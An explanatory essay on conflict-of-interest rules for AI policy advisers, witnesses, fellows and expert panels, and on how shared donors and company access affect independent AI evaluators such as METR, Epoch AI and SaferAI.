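Under section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, an executive branch official commits a crime by taking a personal and substantial part in a matter that will directly and predictably affect their own finances. The same applies to the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer, or anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful.

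Section 208 applies to part-time advisers and to experts on loan from non-profits. It covers work on a rule aimed at one industry, such as licences for AI developers, but not work on a broad policy that affects many kinds of people. Ethics officials can waive it, as the White House did for Sacks. It doesn't apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or congressional staff.

The law also covers only financial interests. An agency fellow whose salary comes from a safety donor could lawfully work on a rule the donor wants, provided neither the fellow nor the employer would profit from it.

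Congress relies on disclosure and its own codes of conduct. Before testifying to a House committee, witnesses from outside government must list related federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, received in the past 36 months. They must also state whether they are directors or trustees of an organisation with an interest in the subject. They don't have to list their shares or private donors. A researcher who lives on Tallinn's grants and an investor with a fortune in AI start-ups could therefore both testify without disclosing those interests on the form. The Senate has no such rule that covers all its committees.

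The Senate has better rules for fellows. If someone works in a Senate office for more than four weeks on outside pay, their supervisor must report who pays them and how much. Full-time fellows who stay longer than 90 days must agree to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Under House guidance, offices should not give fellows work that benefits the sponsoring organisation, other than by educating the fellow. But a report that names Horizon as the payer may not identify Horizon's donors, and a bill can advance a donor's cause without benefiting the organisation that pays the fellow.

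International panels have broader written rules. The UN General Assembly decided in 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. The EU's AI Act also provides for a panel of experts, who must be independent of companies that provide AI systems and must publish declarations of their interests. Because the independence requirement covers only those companies, an expert who depends on a safety foundation could meet it, so readers need the declarations to learn about such ties.

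Ursula von der Leyen took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model for AI. Under that panel's policy, a sincerely held view is not a conflict of interest if the person holding it does not personally gain from it. Bero and Grundy proposed a similar rule for medicine, and AI panels could copy the climate panel's policy.

Stricter conflict-of-interest rules are not always better. Fung and Thompson, who study conflicts among public officials, argue that rules can miss real risks but can also treat harmless circumstances as conflicts. In one of their examples, described by Harvard's Ash Center, the government barred an economist from working on student loans because she had one herself. It would be just as foolish to bar people from working on AI policy because their pension funds own technology shares.

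### Common errors in assessing conflicts

Critics often trace a chain of connections and assume that the last person in it shares the interests of the first. The Substack author Kevin Bass alleged, in a post that drew nearly five million views, that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR, which tests Anthropic's models. Protos repeated the allegation without checking it and compared Dario Amodei to Sam Bankman-Fried as "another curly-haired billionaire", which is not evidence of a conflict of interest. The bankruptcy estate of Bankman-Fried's exchange had already sold its Anthropic shares for $884 million to repay customers.

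A reader can test a chain like this by asking what the person at the end would gain or lose. METR's partial list of donors includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund but neither Moskovitz's foundation nor Coefficient Giving, so the documented link is to Tallinn, not Moskovitz. Even with that link, a METR researcher doesn't get richer when Anthropic's shares rise. The researcher might lose funding by displeasing a donor, but that is a smaller and different interest.

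METR has gone further than most groups to limit such interests. It accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. An earlier policy allowed donations from company employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as those donations made up less than half of METR's funding. Its founder, Beth Barnes, sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict.

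Another mistake is to count only one side's interests. Someone who rejects Tallinn's warnings because he owns shares should also reject Andreessen's reassurances for the same reason, and would then have to examine both men's arguments. Advocates make the same mistake when they call company money corrupting and foundation money independent. A researcher whose foundation grant ends soon may be at least as anxious to please the funder as someone with a permanent job at Google is to please the company.

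Disclosure may not resolve a conflict of interest, though people on both sides treat it as if it did. The experiments with jars of coins are a reason to doubt that it does, and Thompson adds that disclosure helps only if the people who receive it can understand it and have an alternative. A senator who learns that a witness owns shares can call a second witness, but a voter usually can't do anything about it. Disclosure can also come too late. Epoch AI, a research group, didn't reveal that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath test until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Some of the mathematicians who had written the questions didn't know who was paying.

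### Evaluators who share funders

Officials who can't judge an advocate's claims may turn to independent evaluators, but many of these depend on the same few funders. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists almost $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026, and smaller sums from Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Epoch AI has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor shares. It says it takes no position on AI policy and keeps editorial control of what it publishes. Few organisations disclose this much, and Epoch AI's openness makes it easier to criticise than more secretive ones.

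*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack post from 2026, describes several other cases. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices and has consistently ranked Anthropic first. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on projects including its rating method. SaferAI has still lowered Anthropic's score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so these ties have not made it uncritical. Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. An evaluator whose income can fall that far when a few grants end has a strong reason to please its donors, whatever their opinions.

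The post is more reliable about these organisations than about the whole field. In one place it describes $336 million as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety, and in another as its total spending since 2011. The second description can't be right, because the foundation set aside almost that much for global health charities in 2021 alone.

Shared funding matters most when an official counts how many evaluators agree. Suppose five equally reliable evaluators estimate the same risk, and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is r. Averaging their estimates is as informative as averaging 5 ÷ (1 + 4r) independent ones, which is about 1.7 if r is 0.5 and 2.8 if r is 0.2. Nobody has measured r for AI evaluators, and a common funder doesn't prove that it is high. Common training, friends and test methods could raise it even if every group had a different donor. The same arithmetic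 applies to five economists hired by the same technology companies to estimate the cost of a law.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also funds METR, so government money is not entirely separate either. An official who wants a second opinion on METR's work should therefore check whether the second group shares METR's funders, staff or methods, and prefer a group that repeats the test from the beginning.

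That group would probably still need the company's permission. As *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out, companies let METR test unreleased models voluntarily. They also give METR large amounts of free computing access. An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer may still hesitate to publish a harsh report if the developer can refuse access to the next model, and no donor can solve that problem.
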